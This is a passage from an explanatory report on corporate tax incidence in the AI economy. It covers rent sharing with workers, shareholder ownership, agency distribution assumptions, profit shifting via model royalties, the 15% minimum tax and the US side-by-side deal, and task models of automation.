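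Wang and Young also found that workers lose more in bad times than they gain in good ones. When a firm's value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms) rose by 14%, workers received 10% of the extra income. When it fell by 14%, they bore 26% of the loss, mainly because some lost their jobs. A tax on rent doesn't take away a firm's customers, so it gives the firm no reason to lay anyone off, and Risch found no layoffs. The larger losses in bad times therefore don't necessarily mean that estimates from tax cuts understate the harm a tax rise does to workers. Wang and Young caution that taxes needn't have the same effects as changes in demand.

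### Why it matters which workers share

Gale and Thorpe changed one assumption in the Tax Policy Center's model, which normally assigns all the tax on rent to shareholders. In their version, firms share half their rent with workers in the top quarter of the wage distribution, in proportion to each worker's pay. This moves 30% of the tax burden (half of the 60% that falls on rent) from shareholders to workers, whose share rises from 20% to 50%.

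The tax still falls mainly on well-off households. Those between the 60th and 99th percentiles of income bear 61% of it instead of 51%. The top 1% bear about 25% instead of 33%, and the share borne by the bottom 60% falls by 2.3 percentage points. Progressivity, the degree to which a tax takes a larger fraction of higher incomes, rises by 2.5% on one standard measure and falls by 16% on another that gives more weight to the very top, where the burden drops.

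How the burden falls across households depends on which workers share the rent. If firms shared the rent in proportion to all pay, the top 5% of households would bear nearly 30% less of the tax and most other groups would bear more. If they shared it in the pattern that Fuest and colleagues found in German towns, where low-skilled workers lost the most, the burden on the poorest two-fifths of households would more than double and the tax would be regressive. Workers as a group bear 50% of the tax in all these versions.

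Gale and Thorpe consider the German pattern a poor guide to the United States. About half of West German workers had a collective pay agreement in 2009, while about 6% of American workers belonged to a union in 2020. The German records also don't show pay above a ceiling, which affects 13% of the sample, so the study could have missed losses among the best paid.

The simulation assumes that workers bear half of the tax, so its results are not evidence that they do. The 50% figure is based on an average of studies that range from 30% to 80% and on the assumption that pay follows profit after tax. If pay followed profit before tax, the workers' share would return to 20%.

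### Pay at AI firms

All of these estimates of the shared part predate the AI boom. AI companies also pay some of their staff partly in shares, and a tax on profits affects those workers' income more directly through shares than through bonuses.

Suppose an engineer at a profitable AI supplier is due to receive $1m of shares over the next few years. Raising the corporate tax rate from 21% to 28% cuts the company's after-tax profit by 8.9%. If the share price falls by the same proportion, her award loses $89,000 in value on the day investors learn of the change. An office manager at the same company who earns only a salary loses nothing that day. The engineer loses money as a shareholder, although a study of pay records would probably count the loss as a fall in wages.

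The tax doesn't reduce the researcher's future pay if developers compete to hire her. Suppose her work would earn any of several developers $10m a year before tax. Salaries are deductible, so each could offer her up to $10m at either tax rate, and competition between them would give her the rent. If only one developer had a use for her skills, she would have to bargain with it, and the bonus formula would matter again.

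NVIDIA's accounts suggest that the largest suppliers share far less of their rent with workers than the firms in the patent study did, at least in recorded pay. At 30 cents for every dollar of NVIDIA's $77.5bn quarterly operating profit, staff would have received $23bn, but the company spent only $9.2bn on research, sales and administration combined. These costs exclude what employees gain when their share awards rise in price, because companies record an award at its value on the day they grant it. Even so, most of NVIDIA's rent has plainly gone to people who don't work there.

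Employees of firms that deploy AI probably share less in their firms' profits. Gale and Thorpe cite evidence that rent sharing with American workers who earn less than about $150,000 has fallen sharply over four decades, while rent sharing with top executives has grown. An insurer's claims staff are unlikely to receive much of what the insurer earns from automating claims, so a tax on those earnings would take little from them.

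### Who owns the shares

Excess returns are much more concentrated than pay. In the Tax Policy Center's data, the top 1% of households receive more than 40% of excess returns and less than 9% of labour income. But many owners of American companies are not American households. *Who's Left to Tax?* (Rosenthal and Mucciolo, 2024) uses Federal Reserve data to trace who held US shares at the end of 2022.

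| Holder | All US corporate equity | Publicly traded shares |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable US accounts | 27% | 28% |
| Foreign investors | 42% | 32% |
| US retirement accounts | 27% | 34% |
| Others, such as charities | 4% | 6% |

The first column includes whole companies that foreigners own, such as the American subsidiary of the German group Siemens, and leaves out S corporations. The second column better reflects who owns companies like NVIDIA, Microsoft or Alphabet. If investors held the example firm's shares in the second column's proportions, its owners' loss of $5.2m a year would fall on foreigners ($1.7m), retirement accounts ($1.8m), taxable accounts ($1.5m) and others ($0.3m). Holders of taxable accounts would recover part of their loss because they would owe less personal tax on smaller dividends and gains.

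In 1965 taxable accounts held 79% of American corporate equity. Now only about a quarter belongs to people who pay US tax on dividends and capital gains, so the corporate tax is the main US tax on the profits of all other shareholders. A French investor who sells Amazon shares at a profit generally owes no US tax on the gain. The law sets a 30% tax on dividends paid to foreigners, but treaties often cut it to 15% or less. If Congress raised taxes on shareholders instead of companies, the increase would not apply to most shares.

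Retirement accounts hold a third of listed shares, and politicians who oppose corporate taxes often point to pension funds. When those shares fall, people with individual accounts bear the loss. A traditional pension promises a fixed benefit, so the employer has to make up any shortfall. State and local governments and other public employers run plans that hold about three-quarters of the shares in traditional pensions, so local taxpayers, rather than retirees, bear much of that loss. Toder notes that retirement savings are also concentrated among the well-off, though less so than other shares. Relative to income, they matter most to households in the top fifth but below the top 1%.

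### The splits that official analysts use

Congress and the Treasury use fixed assumptions when they publish tables of who gains and loses from a tax bill. According to the Tax Foundation, the Joint Committee on Taxation uses the same split as CBO and describes it as the middle range of the literature. *U.S. Treasury Distributional Analysis Methodology* (Cronin 2022) sets out the Treasury's method, which is closer to the Tax Policy Center's.

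| | Workers | Owners of capital | Tax on rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 25% | 75% | Not separated |
| Joint Committee on Taxation | 25% | 75% | Not separated |
| Treasury | 18% | 81% | 63% of the tax, all on shareholders |
| Tax Policy Center | 20% | 80% | 60% of the tax, all on shareholders |

(The Treasury treats the remaining 1% as a burden on nobody, because it is the government's return on investments that it helped to fund through immediate deductions.)

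The methods assign workers similar shares of the corporate tax overall, but they treat AI proposals differently. If Congress were choosing between a higher tax rate and slower deductions for data centres, the Treasury and the Tax Policy Center would assign workers about a fifth of the burden of the rate rise but half the burden of slower deductions, because the latter falls on the normal return to investment. CBO and the Joint Committee would assign workers a quarter in either case.

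The Tax Policy Center's estimate that rent makes up 60% of the tax base comes from a review of research up to 2012, long before expensing became permanent. If rent were 80% of the base, as Toder thinks recent work may imply, the same method would put only 10% of the tax on workers. If firms shared half of the rent with workers, workers would bear 50% of the tax, whatever rent's share of the base. With permanent expensing, the assumption about rent sharing therefore matters more than the long debate over how mobile capital is. None of the four agencies and research groups includes rent sharing in its standard method.

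They also treat foreign shareholders differently. The Joint Committee assigns them about a fifth of the part of the tax that falls on capital owners, and leaves that share out of American households' burden. The other three spread that share over American investors, which overstates what Americans pay. Toder finds the Joint Committee's approach intuitively right, but points out that nobody counts the foreign corporate taxes that American shareholders bear on their investments abroad.

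Cronin's Treasury tables assign 73% of the corporate tax to the top tenth of families and 48% to the top 1%. The Tax Policy Center assigns about 35% to its top 1%. The Treasury ranks families after adjusting for their size and counts unsold gains as income when the owner dies, so its top 1% isn't the same group as the Tax Policy Center's.

### Do workers bear half or more?

Salmon argues that the official figure of 25% for workers' share of the corporate tax is far too low. Michel, in *Have We Learned Anything New About Who Pays the Corporate Tax?*, puts the share above half and probably near three-quarters. Both rely on the open-economy argument that capital moves abroad and wages fall, and on a range of wage studies.

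Some of Salmon's figures are unreliable. He reports that workers bore 77% of the German business tax, but the published estimate is 51%. He also reports that an extra dollar of tax on European companies lowered their wage bills by 92 cents. Gale and Thorpe give 49 cents for the same research by Arulampalam and colleagues, and Salmon's own summary of it says "roughly half". He cites an estimate that owners of firms bear only 25% of American state taxes, but that figure came from a comment on Suárez Serrato and Zidar's model, and their later estimates put the owners' share at about half. He also cites a study of shop prices, a draft of which estimates that workers bear 28–36% and customers bear more. This evidence supports his claim that shareholders bear less than official tables assume, but not that workers bear most.

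Michel relies on a review by Steve Entin, who thought workers most likely bear 70% or more of the tax. Some older cross-country studies put the workers' share above 200%, which Gale and Thorpe consider roughly ten times too large to be plausible. Michel defends such results with an estimate by Christina and David Romer that each $1 of tax increases has lowered American GDP by about $3. Workers receive roughly two-thirds of output, so they would lose $2, or 200% of the tax. But capital owners would lose the other $1 of output plus the $1 of tax. Total private income would fall by $4, and workers would bear half of that. The Romers' estimate also covers many kinds of tax increases, so it is weak evidence about a profits tax with expensing.

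Michel's stronger argument is that comparing firms misses pay gains that occur at all firms, such as the estimated $750 a year from the 2017 law. But part of that gain came from faster deductions for investment, so raising the tax rate while keeping those deductions would undo much less of it.

Kimberly Clausing, an economist who studies multinational companies, takes the opposite view. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns for higher taxes on companies, quotes her as saying that the tax falls "largely on capital or shareholders". Clausing tested the link between corporate taxes and wages across countries in many ways and, according to Toder, mostly found no link. That is good evidence against the estimates above 200%, which came from similar data. It is weaker evidence that wages don't fall at all, because comparisons between countries can easily miss a modest effect like the one in German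 towns.

Her broader claim is better supported. Workers' share is 25–40% in the estimates for American states and 15% in Margolin's model of France. Workers would bear half of a higher rate on AI profits only if firms shared about half of their rent with staff and cut pay when the tax on it rose. Risch's 11–18%, from the most direct American test of that, is well short of half.

Clausing also argues that the tax should be compared with whatever would replace it. In Brookings' *The future of US international corporate tax reform* (2026), she writes that governments reluctant to tax mobile profits turn to other taxes, which typically burden workers. A payroll tax that raised the same amount would fall mostly on wages, including the wages of people who earn too little to share in any company's rent.

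## What happens when AI profits are booked in another country?

Clausing's point about mobile profits applies especially to AI. A company that has trained a model can move the sales rights abroad far more easily than it can move the engineers who built the model. If it reports the profit abroad, a higher tax rate at home raises less revenue, and the amounts that owners and workers lose also change.

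### How a model's profit moves abroad

A multinational group consists of a parent company and the affiliates it controls. Each affiliate pays tax separately in its own country, although the same shareholders own them all. An AI developer could shift profit in these steps:

1. The group sets up an affiliate in a country with a low tax rate.
2. The affiliate buys the right to sell the group's software or trained model in some part of the world, or pays part of the development cost in return for that right. The right is cheapest early on, before anyone knows whether the model will sell.
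3. The affiliate licenses the model to the group's sales companies in high-tax countries.
4. The sales companies collect money from customers, pay the affiliate royalties (fees for using intellectual property) and deduct them from their taxable profit.
5. The affiliate pays tax on the royalties at its own low rate.

The engineers, the chips and the customers all stay where they were.

Most countries require affiliates to charge each other an arm's-length price, the price that unrelated companies would have agreed. Souillard (2022), in *Profit Shifting, Employee Pay, and Inequalities*, explains that this rule is hard to enforce for intellectual property because unrelated companies seldom make similar deals, so tax authorities have little to compare an affiliate's royalty with. AI developers sell access to their models through unrelated cloud companies, but this gives only a partial benchmark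 because access to a model differs from the right to sell it across a continent.

AI models go out of date quickly, which makes them less convenient than drug patents for booking profits abroad. A corporate group has to transfer each new generation to its foreign affiliate, or have the affiliate pay a share of the development costs every year. A developer with large losses saves no tax by paying royalties now, but it might still move the rights early to save tax later.

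Firms commonly use intellectual property to shift profits abroad. *Shift or Share?* (Chiocchetti, Francois and colleagues, 2025) studied 314 large French multinationals and found that affiliates holding intellectual property received about 150% more shifted profit than other affiliates. Among affiliates in the same country, the gap was still 75–100%.

### What a higher rate then collects

Suppose a group earns $100m in a country that taxes profit at 25%, and its sales company there pays $60m in royalties to an affiliate taxed at 15%.

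| | No royalties | $60m in royalties |
|---|---|---|
| Tax in the high-tax country at 25% | $25m | $10m |
| Tax in the affiliate's country at 15% | – | $9m |
| Total tax | $25m | $19m |
| Total tax if the 25% rate rises to 30% | $30m | $21m |
| Extra tax from the rise | $5m | $2m |

The high-tax country loses $15m a year in tax. The affiliate's country collects $9m of that, and the group saves the other $6m. If the high-tax country raises its rate to 30%, it collects an extra $2m instead of $5m, because only $40m of profit is left there to tax.

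The $2m is based on royalties staying the same, but the tax rise widens the gap between the two rates from 10 points to 15. In Chiocchetti and colleagues' model, shifting becomes more costly as a group shifts more, and the fraction of profit it shifts is proportional to the gap. A group that shifts $20m of its $100m profit at a 10-point gap would shift $30m at a 15-point gap, and the high-tax country would collect $21m instead of $20m. At the wider gap, the group in the table would shift $90m, and the country's revenue would fall from $10m to $3m.

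Real groups probably respond less than that. France cut its corporate tax rate from about 33% to 25% between 2016 and 2022, yet the total profit that large French groups shifted abroad stayed near €20bn a year. Tax authorities would probably also challenge a royalty that took nine-tenths of a company's profit.

### Which employees gain and lose

Shareholders receive most of the tax saving, since they own whatever the group keeps. Employees can gain or lose, depending on whether their pay follows the local company's profit or the whole group's.

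French law gives an unusually clear view of the first case. A company there with more than 50 employees must pay them a share of its profit according to this formula:

```
profit share = ½ × (wages ÷ value added) × (after-tax profit − 5% of shareholders' equity)
```

Suppose a French subsidiary has value added of €100m, wages of €60m, a profit of €40m and equity of €100m. After tax at 25%, it keeps €30m, which is €25m more than 5% of its equity. Wages are 60% of value added, so its staff receive half of 60% of that €25m, or €7.5m. If the subsidiary pays a €10m royalty to an affiliate abroad, its value added falls to €90m and its profit to €30m. The staff then receive €5.8m, a loss of €1.7m, or 2.8% of their wages. If the affiliate is taxed at 15%, the group saves €1m in tax. It also saves €1.25m from paying its staff less, after allowing for the smaller tax deduction.

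Chiocchetti and colleagues applied the formula to real subsidiaries. They first estimated how much profit each group had shifted. To do this, they divided its worldwide profit between countries in proportion to payroll and the cost of physical capital, and counted a difference from reported profit as shifting only where the group had a tax reason for it. The 314 groups shifted €22bn a year, or 19% of their foreign profits, and more than half of it went to Switzerland, Singapore, the Netherlands, Hong Kong and Luxembourg. France lost €3.7bn a year in tax. The 15 largest groups did almost half of the shifting, mainly because they earned so much of the profit.

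Employees of French subsidiaries that shifted profit out lost €919 a year each, or 2.6% of their net pay. The lowest-paid tenth lost 3.2% and the highest-paid tenth 2.3%, because companies typically divide part of the profit share equally among staff. For these figures, the researchers assumed the groups would have invested and hired just as much in France without shifting profit. When they allowed for lower investment and wages under a heavier tax burden, the estimated loss fell to €357, or 1.0%.

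Averaged over all 2.1 million employees of the groups' French subsidiaries, including subsidiaries that shifted nothing, the loss was 0.7%, or only 0.02% after allowing for firms' responses. Some groups shift profit into France to use its special tax regimes, and their employees gain. The French estimates also depend on assumptions about how profitable a subsidiary would have been without shifting. Adjusting for differences in price markups between countries cut the estimate of profit shifted out of France from €10bn to €6bn, and using the productivity of purely domestic firms cut it to almost nothing. Chiocchetti and colleagues distrust the second result because the productivity data don't match the profits they observe at French firms.

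In Norway, by contrast, service companies that shifted profits paid wages about 2% higher than comparable companies, according to *Pennies from Haven* (Alstadsæter, Bjørkheim and colleagues, 2022). Chief executives earned nearly 10% more, while low-skilled workers generally gained nothing. The study counted a company as a profit shifter if its group included an affiliate in a tax haven, a low-tax country that also offers financial secrecy. The premium remained when the researchers compared shifters only with other multinationals, which suggests that it came from the haven affiliate and not from size or foreign trade.

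Alstadsæter and colleagues attribute the premium to rent sharing. Their own summary, Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Pennies from Haven*, puts the extra pay at 450m kroner in 2018. It also estimates that the taxes on this pay, 273m kroner, offset 12% of the corporate tax that Norway lost. The lost tax was therefore about 2.3bn kroner, and workers received roughly a fifth of it. (The longer version of the study puts the offset at only 3%, which would imply a much smaller share.)

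Souillard found a sharper split between executives and other staff at large listed American companies from 1993 to 2013. After a company opened its first affiliates in tax havens, its chief executive and chief financial officer earned about 8% more if their pay depended on profit after tax. Pay for other staff fell by 3% at most. Souillard argues that workers bargain less effectively because they can't see the profit that the company moves to tax havens, while senior executives know the true figures. Inequality widened most at companies with many intangible assets, a group that would include most AI suppliers. Engineers at AI suppliers may do better than the other staff in the study because they receive part of their pay in shares.

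If a company's tax avoidance shields its workers from the tax, a tax cut should raise wages most at companies that avoid little. Eichfelder and Nguyen (2026), in *Corporate Tax Incidence and Tax Avoidance*, tested this on Germany's 2008 reform, which cut the combined tax rate on company profits from about 38.6% to 29.8%. They used six measures to identify low-avoidance companies, including tax paid relative to profit and whether the company operated only in Germany. Some tests also used companies in neighbouring countries as a comparison. Wages did not rise significantly faster at low-avoidance companies on any of the six measures. The study found signs of extra hiring, but these disappeared in several alternative tests.

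The result weakens Fuest and colleagues' explanation that wage effects are near zero at large and foreign-owned firms because those firms escape the tax. It could instead mean that German workers at all but small companies bear little of the tax. The average company in the sample had 196 employees, and Fuest and colleagues found the clearest wage losses at much smaller ones. An American study by Dyreng and colleagues, which Eichfelder and Nguyen discuss, did find that companies able to pass the tax on to workers put less effort into avoiding it.

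### Workers in the low-tax country

Few people work in the places that receive shifted profit. *Treasure Islands, Real Jobs?* (Cabral, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) examines a low-tax zone on the Portuguese island of Madeira, where most companies paid no tax on foreign business until the end of 2011. The zone had about 1,700 workers, and its companies received over €1bn in tax benefits in 2010, or roughly €600,000 per worker. Its employees earned at least 14% more than similar workers elsewhere in Portugal, and top executives over 40% more.

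From 2012 a company could keep a low tax rate, now 4–5%, only if it employed a minimum number of people. A company with taxable income of up to €2m needed one worker, and one with €26–40m needed 51. Total employment hardly changed. Some companies left, and some of their workers dropped out of Portuguese employment. Workers who stayed earned about 8% more two years later, often by working part-time for several companies at once. This extra pay cost companies only about 0.9% of their yearly tax benefits. New recruits earned 30% less than established staff, frequently on temporary contracts. The requirement therefore did little to create stable, full-time jobs.

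Adams, Joshi and Markle (2024) found that countries receiving shifted profit later had faster economic growth. They also found some evidence of faster job growth in the eight largest havens. Growth figures partly count the booked profit, so the employment result is better evidence of how residents fared.

### Can ending profit shifting cost jobs?

A group that can shift profit pays less tax on what it earns at home, so it may invest more at home. In the example with $60m of royalties, the group pays an average of 19% instead of 25%. If it shifts the same fraction of the profit from each new investment, and investors require 8%, it has these user costs:

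| | With shifting | Without shifting |
|---|---|---|
| No deduction for equipment | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| Expensing | 7.4% | 8.0% |

Ending the profit shifting raises the user cost of capital by 8% of its previous level in both cases. Under expensing, however, the increase only returns the user cost to 8%, its level without any tax. The shifting had turned the tax into a subsidy, because the group deducted its investment at 25% and paid only 19% on the resulting profit.

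The largest test comes from Puerto Rico, where Section 936 of the American tax code let companies earn profit almost free of federal tax until Congress began to phase it out in 1996. *Unintended Consequences of Eliminating Tax Havens* (Suárez Serrato, 2018) compared companies that lost the benefit with similar ones that had never used it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' summary, affected companies cut investment by 23% worldwide and 38% in the United States, and cut about a million American jobs. Employment, income and house prices fell in places where these companies had more establishments.

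Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Suárez Serrato attributes this to the higher cost of investing at home. The size of the effect is hard to explain that way. The change raised the affected companies' tax rates by about 3.5 percentage points, which would increase the cost of investing by roughly 5% even with no deductions, so a 38% fall in investment implies an extraordinarily strong response. Chiocchetti and colleagues take a much smaller figure from the same study, a 1.77% fall in investment for each point of tax, which would mean a drop of about 6%. The comparison also can't show how many of the million jobs moved to other companies.

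Davies, Lopez-Forero and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Profits, Lost Jobs?*, found that starting to use tax havens can also reduce employment at home. In 2006 the European Court of Justice ruled that companies could use low-tax countries within the European Union if they did genuine business there. After the ruling, haven use lowered home employment at Norwegian and French multinationals by 6%, mostly among highly skilled workers. The researchers link the losses partly to the ruling's condition, which gave companies a reason to move skilled jobs along with their profits.

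Both results can be true because one policy made American investment cheaper and the other encouraged companies to move staff. For AI, much depends on whether additional investment creates more profit that a company can shift abroad. A data centre owner would have trouble shifting much of the extra profit as royalties, because it earns money from machines in a particular place and a tax authority can compare its fees with those of other providers. A model developer could shift more of its extra profit. If anti-avoidance rules discourage investment, research is therefore more likely than data centres to shrink or move.

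### The 15% minimum tax

Since 2024 many countries have applied a minimum tax of 15% to groups with annual revenue of at least €750m, under an agreement known as Pillar Two. If an affiliate's tax bill falls below 15% of its profit, governments may collect the difference in a fixed order. The affiliate's own country can collect first, if it has a domestic top-up tax, followed by the parent company's country under the income inclusion rule. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect under the undertaxed profits rule.

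If the affiliate in the example had been in a country with a 5% rate, it would have paid $3m on its $60m of royalties, and a top-up of $6m would have brought the bill to the $9m in the table. The minimum tax therefore leaves a group some reason to shift profit out of a 25% country, but much less than before. It also exempts a small return on payroll and physical assets, eventually 5% of each. An AI company that put $1,000m of chips and buildings in a low-tax country could shelter $50m of profit there from the minimum tax, which gives it a reason to move data centres as well as paper profits.

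American groups are now treated differently. On 5 January 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs the negotiations, announced that 147 countries and territories had agreed to a "side-by-side" arrangement. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), it excludes groups with an American parent from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on the ground that American law already taxes their foreign profit adequately. It applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later, and only the United States qualified when it was announced, according to the accounting network RSM. The European Union has confirmed that the package applies under its own rules, according to Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026).

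American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes a renewed commitment to those taxes as part of what other countries received in exchange. Much of the money therefore goes to the low-tax countries where groups report their profit. Ireland's deputy prime minister expects €5bn from the tax next year and €3bn a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls. Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026) asks whether they will return the money to companies through other incentives. If they do, the groups' owners will recover part of the tax.

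Britain, one of the countries further down the order, will collect about £600m a year less from the minimum tax because of the exemption, leaving £1.6bn, according to a parliamentary committee's figures in Morning Star's *Britain losing £600m a year from US exemption to landmark international* (2026).

### How the United States taxes foreign profit

American law has two rules for foreign income that matter to AI suppliers, and the 2025 tax act changed both starting in 2026. If a company keeps its intellectual property in the United States and sells to customers abroad, it can deduct a third of the resulting profit, called foreign-derived deduction-eligible income (FDDEI), which lowers the tax rate on that profit from 21% to about 14%. If a foreign affiliate earns the profit instead, the parent owes American tax on it at 12.6%, less a credit for 90% of the foreign tax.

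Suppose an American supplier earns $40m from American customers and $60m from foreign ones, and Congress raises the general rate to 28% without changing these special deductions.

| | At 21% | At 28% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights held in the US: American tax | $16.8m | $22.4m | +$5.6m |
| Rights held by an affiliate taxed at 15%: American tax | $8.4m | $13.2m | +$4.8m |
| Rights held by an affiliate taxed at 15%: foreign tax | $9.0m | $9.0m | – |

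The tax increase would raise $7m if the full rate applied to all $100m, but it raises less in both cases. The company's total tax bill is almost the same wherever it holds the rights, so an American AI supplier now gains little on foreign sales by moving a model's rights to a country with a 15% tax rate.

The same adjustment lowers the estimate of NVIDIA's extra tax. That tax would be $5.4bn a quarter if the full rate applied to all of its profit, but about $4.7bn if two-fifths of the profit qualified for the export deduction.

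The export deduction also changes how a higher tax rate affects investment. An American developer deducts its research at 21% but pays 14% on the profit the research earns abroad, so the research has a user cost of 7.3% when investors require 8%. At a general rate of 28%, the research deduction is worth more, the export rate rises to 18.7%, and the user cost falls to 7.1%. A higher rate would therefore make research for foreign markets slightly more attractive, as long as the developer has enough profit to use the deductions.

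In her Brookings paper, Clausing proposes raising the tax rates on both home and foreign income and narrowing the gap between them. The general rate would be 27%, or 29.7% for companies with more than $50m of income, and nearly all foreign income would be taxed at about 23% or 25%. She would also repeal the export deduction and adopt the undertaxed profits rule. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that her plan would raise $4.0tn over ten years. With a smaller gap, companies would have less reason to shift profits abroad, so more of the higher tax would fall on the owners of companies with large rents. The smaller gap would also bring back the objection from Puerto Rico, but Clausing would move the tax base closer to pure profit, which limits the damage to investment.

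### A country that only uses AI

Many countries have banks, hospitals and insurers that use AI but no company that supplies it. Such a country can tax the firms that use AI, but it usually can't tax the supplier's profit, because tax treaties generally let a country tax a foreign company's business profit only if the company has a fixed place of business there. Where a supplier has a local sales company, royalties paid abroad can remove most of that company's profit.

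The insurer in the earlier example, which saves $50m a year with AI for a $30m fee, would owe its country $5m in tax on the $20m gain at a 25% rate. If the supplier raised the fee to $45m, the country would collect only $1.25m. The country can tax less as the supplier captures more of the rent. The minimum tax doesn't help, because a domestic top-up applies only to profit that groups report in the country and that is taxed there at less than 15%. The undertaxed profits rule might have let the country tax a foreign supplier's low-taxed profit if the supplier had staff or equipment there, but the side-by-side arrangement exempts American groups from that rule.

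A withholding tax is one alternative. The insurer would deduct, say, 10% from the fee and send it to its own government. Who bears this tax depends on the supplier's position:

- **The supplier can insist on $30m after tax.** It raises the fee to $33.3m. The insurer bears the whole $3.3m, its taxable profit falls by the same amount, and the government gains about $2.5m after losing some profits tax. All of the money comes from inside the country.
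- **The supplier already charges the most the insurer will pay.** At a fee of $50m it can't raise the price, so it receives $45m and its shareholders lose the $5m.

When an insurer pays a foreign supplier for AI, the supplier's owners bear most of a withholding tax on the fee only if the supplier has already captured most of the gain. That is also when a tax on the insurer's own profit raises the least. Competition between suppliers, or a free open-weight model, would keep the fee down and leave more of the gain with the insurer. If the supplier's home country gave a credit for the withholding tax, its treasury would bear the tax instead. Many treaties limit or prohibit such taxes. Digital services taxes avoid the treaties, but customers have paid much of their cost.

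Some governments would like to tax a share of each supplier's worldwide profit in proportion to its local sales. Local customers could pay part of such a tax, though they wouldn't bear a tax on rent. A supplier with a worldwide profit margin of 30% would owe a country with a 25% rate about 7.5 cents for each extra dollar of sales there, which would affect its local price much like a 7.5% levy on revenue. A tax on the profit from local sales alone would avoid this problem, but the country would have to work out how much of the cost of training a model to attribute to its own customers.

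Either approach would need other countries to agree. According to RegFollower, a tax news service, critics of the side-by-side arrangement think it has weakened the OECD's position and moved momentum for reform towards the United Nations. Successful reform there would shift income between countries as well as between shareholders and everyone else. Foreigners hold about a third of listed American shares, but if a country only uses AI, nearly all of its suppliers' shareholders live abroad. A tax that reached those suppliers' rents would cost the country's residents very little, while a tax on its own AI-deploying firms falls mainly on residents, except where foreigners own those firms too.

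## Does the answer change when AI replaces workers?

The argument that workers pay part of a profits tax assumes that machines make workers more productive, so less investment means lower pay. But an AI system that does an employee's job may not make that employee more productive. If AI mostly replaces people, a tax that slowed its spread might leave workers better off.

### How much workers gain from more machines

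Suppose businesses use only machines and workers, and doubling both doubles their output (constant returns to scale). Under competition, a worker's pay equals what one more worker would add to output, which depends only on the number of machines per worker. Hiring more people for the same machines lowers pay because each person has fewer machines to work with. Buying more machines for the same people gives each person more to work with, so pay rises or, at worst, stays the same.

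The size of the gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. If it is 2, a 1% rise in the cost of labour relative to machines leads firms to use 2% more machines per worker. Each 1% rise in machines per worker raises pay by a percentage equal to capital's share of output (0.3 in the table) divided by this elasticity. The table's last column repeats the earlier calculation for a small open country that raises its profit tax rate from 21% to 28% without expensing.

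| Elasticity of substitution | Pay rise from 10% more machines per worker | Pay loss from the tax rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 50 | 0.06% | 0.7% |
| Perfect substitutes | 0% | 0% |

As the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers rises, workers gain less from each machine, but investors also withdraw more machines when the tax goes up, because firms can more easily manage without them. The two effects nearly cancel at first. Workers' loss from the tax disappears entirely only when machines and workers are perfect substitutes. Output is then AK + L, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and each machine does the work of A people. One more worker adds one unit of output however many machines there are, so pay doesn't depend on investment.

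Economists disagree about how much this limit matters. In a New York Times article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: How to Tax AI*, Peter Coy describes Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's argument that advanced AI and robots undermine the usual case against taxing capital. The economist Brian Albrecht replies that the case holds until robots have taken over completely. The last column mostly supports Albrecht, since workers still lose 2.4% of their pay at an elasticity of 10. But with expensing, the tax doesn't raise the cost of machines, so every figure in that column would be zero.

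### When AI takes over tasks

Task models divide production into tasks, each done by a machine or a person. In a hypothetical economy, production takes 100 tasks and firms spend equally on each. Machines do 30 of them and people do 70, so workers receive $70 of every $100 of output. A machine produces as much in a task as a person does, and there are 80 machines for every 100 workers. AI then lets machines do ten more tasks.

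| | Before AI | AI takes over ten tasks | After investors add machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines per 100 workers | 80 | 80 | 138 |
| Output | $100.0 | $104.1 | $129.5 |
| Wages | $70.0 | $62.4 | $77.7 |
| Income from machines | $30.0 | $41.6 | $51.8 |

At first pay falls by 11%, because people crowd into the remaining 60 tasks and the extra $4 of output isn't enough to make up for it. But the return on each machine rises by 39%, so investors add machines until the return is back at its old level. By then pay is 11% higher than before AI.

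A heavy tax on handing tasks to AI would protect workers from the initial drop in pay, but they would also miss the later gain. A tax that only discouraged investors from adding machines would prolong the period of low pay, and a profits tax without expensing is closer to this second kind. In the middle column, a machine does a task for 17% less than a worker. Raising the rate from 21% to 28% adds about 10% to the cost of a machine, which isn't enough to stop firms from replacing the worker. In the long run the higher rate would lower pay by 6%, compared with 4% before AI, because workers now depend on machines for more of the other tasks.

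The later gain isn't certain, because shortages of chips and electricity could keep investors from adding machines for years. The example also treats all workers alike, but the people who used to do the ten tasks may never earn as much again.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, give another reason why firms might automate too much. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, so the whole industry loses sales. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages and AI can do it for $30. With their illustrative values, the displaced worker recovers $30 of the lost pay elsewhere and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products. The industry loses $35 of sales, but if ten firms share the market equally, the firm that automates loses only $3.50. It will automate the task if fitting AI into its business costs less than $66.50. All ten firms would earn more if they automated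 only when that cost was below $35.

A profits tax doesn't change how much firms automate as long as they can deduct the full cost of fitting the AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would instead charge firms $31.50 per automated task. Their basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. They still find too much automation when they relax that assumption, but their model covers only one industry, so it can't show that spending lost there could go to another.

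### What to tax as wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents heavily at every stage of AI's development, but would leave the normal return untaxed for as long as people consume most of what the economy produces. As labour's share of income falls, governments can raise a smaller share of output from taxes on wages. Suppose people work 0.5% more when their take-home pay rises by 1%. By Korinek and Lockwood's formula, a government can raise at most 52% of output by taxing wages when workers receive 70% of output, and 9.5% when workers receive 10%. Output might be much larger by then, so the revenue could still grow in dollars.

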